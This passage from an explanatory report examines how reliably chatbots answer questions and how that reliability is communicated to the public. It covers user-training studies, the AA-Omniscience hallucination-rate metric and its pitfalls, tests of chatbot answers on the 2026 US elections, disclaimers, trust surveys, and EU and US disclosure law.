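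The improvement was uneven. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Where people got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not quite fit. An accurate list of descriptions can still mislead people who have trouble deciding which one covers their question.

Stringham and colleagues followed up a study that had taught people the same descriptions and found no improvement in their final answers. They argue that the earlier study measured the wrong thing, since people can correctly decide not to trust the AI and still not know the answer themselves. This is a good explanation, but for someone who needs the right answer, the final answer matters more than a correct prediction. The new study had no group that repeated the questions without the lesson, so practice may account for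 some of the gain. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Many of the paid online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail. Pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. For three of them, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information, so the chatbot's answer was likely to be poor.

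| | Without workshop | With workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting it | 28% | 59% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They were not clearly better at telling good prompts from incomplete ones, so Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on the problems they noticed. What pupils reported about their own knowledge and habits did not predict how they behaved, so questionnaires may be a poor way to judge such courses.

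The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond two days. The pupils also practised on a relatively visible kind of failure. Someone who rereads a science problem can notice that an answer misses the point, but an invented citation looks complete. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which Mata's lawyers needed to do.

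## Telling the public how reliable a system is

People who have never attended a workshop on chatbots still see published error rates and the disclaimers under the chat box. These general statements about reliability can't show which answers are bad. At best, they help people decide how much to check. An error rate can easily mislead anyone who doesn't know what it is a percentage of.

### A hallucination rate of 57%

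AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. From the numbers in these four groups (*c*, *p*, *i* and *a*), Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, calculate three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

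The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. The rest it answered only partially or not at all.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, leads the current version of the test, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got 79 − 67, or 12%, wrong. That leaves 9% with a partial answer or none, and the hallucination rate is

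$$\frac{12}{12+9} \approx 57\%$$

(The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

The model was wrong on 12% of all the questions, and on at most about 13% of those it tried to answer, but someone who sees "hallucination rate: 57%" could reasonably think it is wrong most of the time.

The table compares it with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model that had one of the lowest hallucination rates in November 2025, and with an imaginary model that never answers. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

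| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Haiku looks about twice as reliable as Fable 5.2 if judged by hallucination rate alone, but Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones. Haiku's results also come from an earlier version of the test, before Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

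A low hallucination rate can come from good judgement or from declining nearly every question, and the rate alone doesn't show which. A model that never answers would have a perfect rate, and its index of 0 would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a future version of the index could subtract half a point for an error instead of a full point. No real model declined every question, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of them. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third in the current ranking by hallucination rate, at 8%.

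The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 30 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 50. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 70 questions it didn't get right, which is 20/70, or 29%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 45 of the questions it declined, it will still get 20 wrong, but its rate will be 20/25, or 80%.

The hallucination rate is useful more narrowly, to developers trying to undo the effects of grading that rewards guessing, because it measures what a model does when it doesn't have the answer. It makes sense only alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the weight in the company's overall ranking of models and the hallucination rate 5%. A model that never answered would still score 5 of those 15 points, compared with about 10 for Fable 5.2.

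### Hard questions and ordinary ones

Even the 12% is not an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 is wrong in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the original questions from authoritative sources, aiming for facts that only an expert would know, and then tested them on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. One question asks which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. The models cannot search the web, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, an instruction few users think to add.

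Choosing hard questions raises the error rate by design. If questions of type *k* make up a share $w_k$ of what someone asks, and the model gets a share $e_k$ of them wrong, then that person's error rate is

$$\sum_k w_k e_k$$

If 5% of someone's questions are as hard as the benchmark's, and the model gets 12% of those and 1% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate is about 1.6%. For a lawyer who asks about obscure cases all day, the rate would be much closer to 12%. The benchmark measures only the error rate on hard questions. It doesn't measure the error rate on the other questions or the share of each kind, which varies from user to user.

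This qualification is easy to miss. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the original test, opens with the claim that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and includes the words "when given a difficult question" only further down.

Ordinary use can also be harder than the benchmark. Every AA-Omniscience question includes the necessary context and has one short, exact answer. Users leave out details and ask for long answers, and a model that searches the web can misread what it finds. So the error rate in everyday use could be higher or lower than the benchmark's.

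### Testing one everyday use

Testing chatbots on one real task gives people information closer to what they need. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups asked chatbots questions that voters ask, such as how to register or vote by mail. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. In June, the institute asked six models 15 questions for each of ten states, with web search turned on, and checked the answers against official sources.

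The results may differ from the answers voters get. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that companies add to their consumer products. They also asked every question without an account or earlier conversation, whereas a real user's history can change the answer.

In English, 6% of the answers were inaccurate. For example, Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late. Another 6% were outdated, and 16% had the right basic answer but an omission, such as a missing required step, that could make a person lose their vote. The researchers could truthfully have reported an error rate of 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on which of these they counted as errors.

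States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports much lower rates for ChatGPT and Google's AI search results. Between 7% and 8% of the answers contained a factual error in autumn 2025, and none did in early 2026. But ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor was incomplete 89% of the time. The second round also covered three states instead of six, and partway through it Google replaced written answers with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses in that round contained only links, so they were unlikely to contain a factual error.

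Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Inaccurate | 6% |
| The same | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
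| The same | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | At least one factual error | 36% |
| The same | Poor accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

All of these figures describe chatbots answering questions about American elections in 2026. Most of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions, the models and the definition of failure.

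Accuracy also varied widely by model and language. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of de la Fuente and colleagues' English questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 English questions once, so the margin of error for those four is about eight points, too large to rank them reliably. The average across all six models was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. One of the four weaker models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic offers free, so a user who knows that a Claude model leads AA-Omniscience could easily expect too much from the free one. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where outdated answers are more likely than in the country as a whole.

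### Putting a rate into words

People understand some ways of stating a rate better than others. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts that start from the complete group. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found a similar advantage but lower success rates, 4% for probabilities and 24% for natural frequencies, so natural frequencies help but the problems remain hard.

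Natural frequencies also make it easier to see why most flags from the imaginary detector described earlier are false alarms. Of 1,000 claims, 20 are false, and the detector flags 16 of them. It also flags 147 of the 980 true claims, so only 16 of the 163 flagged claims are false.

The same approach would improve the 57% figure: "Out of 100 questions that only an expert would know, without web search, the model got 79 right and 12 wrong. It gave a partial answer or none to the other 9." This version includes the right answers, which the 57% figure leaves out, and describes the questions. For voting, a usable statement might be that GPT-5.5 fully and correctly answered 134 of 150 questions that voters in ten states might have asked in June 2026. Readers would still have to judge how closely their question resembles those, which is the reference-class problem again.

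Companies may worry that people will trust them less if they admit to errors. The best evidence on this concerns statistics rather than chatbots. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. When a figure came with a numerical range, people saw that it was uncertain but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Vague wording, such as a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower, reduced trust more.

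The eight chatbot users interviewed by Warren and colleagues reacted in a similar way to imagined cases. One took a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. Several found a low-confidence label on a right answer confusing but acceptable, though they said they would lose trust if a wrong answer had a high-confidence label. "I'll be very mad", one said. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and users may not react as they imagine they would. Some loss of trust may also be a good thing. A voter who relied completely on a chatbot that gives a full and correct answer less than two thirds of the time should trust it less.

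### "Can make mistakes"

Most people never look up an error rate, but they often see disclaimers. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* quotes ChatGPT's: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The first sentence would be equally true of a chatbot that was wrong once in 10,000 answers and one that was wrong half the time. The second sensibly ties checking to the stakes, but whether a check is worth five minutes also depends on how likely an error is.

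A disclaimer also appears under every answer. In the Mata case, the same line would have appeared under both the correct account of the two-year limit and the invented *Varghese*. Its AUROC as a signal of which answers are wrong is exactly 0.5, the same as that of System A's constant 70%. It can still inform people who don't know that chatbots make things up, but most regular users already know that.

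Experiments have found that disclaimers have little effect on trust. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had 508 people evaluate a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the uncertain quality of the chatbot's training data made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study of AI advice on serious decisions, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 over 378 ratings and was generally high whichever disclaimer people saw. Participants rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5 on average, so they may have overestimated the effect.

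Both studies measured what people thought of the information, not whether they checked it. A disclaimer could prompt people to check the information without lowering their opinion of the chatbot. The experiment by Liao and Sundar described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, since a small warning icon had no effect on trust in answers that were all false.

More specific wording might work better. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked repeated, vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct suggestions such as "double-check for accuracy". The paper recommends against reminding regular users every time, though beginners may need it more often. But people can still ignore wording they like, and "double-check for accuracy" leaves out where to look. When States United asked ChatGPT for the nearest polling place, 88%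 of its answers mentioned the state's election website, compared with only 34% for other voting questions, where it could produce an answer by itself.

A warning that appears only on certain topics can at least set those topics apart. Medical warnings used to do this, but O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, reports that they have largely disappeared. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher she quotes, suggests that dropping them may be one way companies try to win trust and increase use. The medical warnings may not have prevented many errors if they worked like general disclaimers, but without them users lose a reminder in a field where a mistake can do serious harm.

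### What people say about trust, and what they do

Surveys often find that more people use AI than trust it. In 2025, KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

The same split appears in politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (April 2026) found that 63% of American adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, and 56% said they never used one to learn about politics. Yet 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results, according to a Pew survey cited by States United. Someone who searches for a voter registration deadline may rely on AI without deciding to trust it.

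People's sense of responsibility is also a poor guide to their behaviour. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 89.5% of respondents said that checking a chatbot's answers was fully or mostly their own job, but only 29.9% regularly did it and 35.5% rarely or never did. Warren and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of the chatbot users they surveyed never checked. Part of this difference must come from the F-Secure figure combining "rarely" with "never", which makes it easy for headlines to overstate how many people "don't check". Both surveys also depend on people remembering and admitting what they do.

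It isn't clear whether higher or lower stated trust would be an improvement. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. A campaign that lowered everyone's trust equally would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, but this correlation doesn't show that teaching people about chatbots would help.

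### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires disclosure of accuracy, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires the instructions for such a system to state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires them to include any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, which comes close to requiring the reference class. The instructions go to the organisation using the system, not to the applicants it assesses. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

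A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone asks it a legal or medical question. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI meant to help courts research the law, but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to find precedents. Article 50 requires providers of any chatbot to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It does not require them to disclose how often the system is wrong. Developers of general-purpose models must describe their models' capabilities and limitations to the companies that build products on them, but not to the public.

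In the United States, the main federal constraint is the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive business practices. Companies don't have to publish an error rate under the Act, but they must not mislead people with any rate they do publish. States have similar laws. In 2024, the Texas attorney general challenged Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing, but under the settlement it must explain what any such figure means and how it was calculated.
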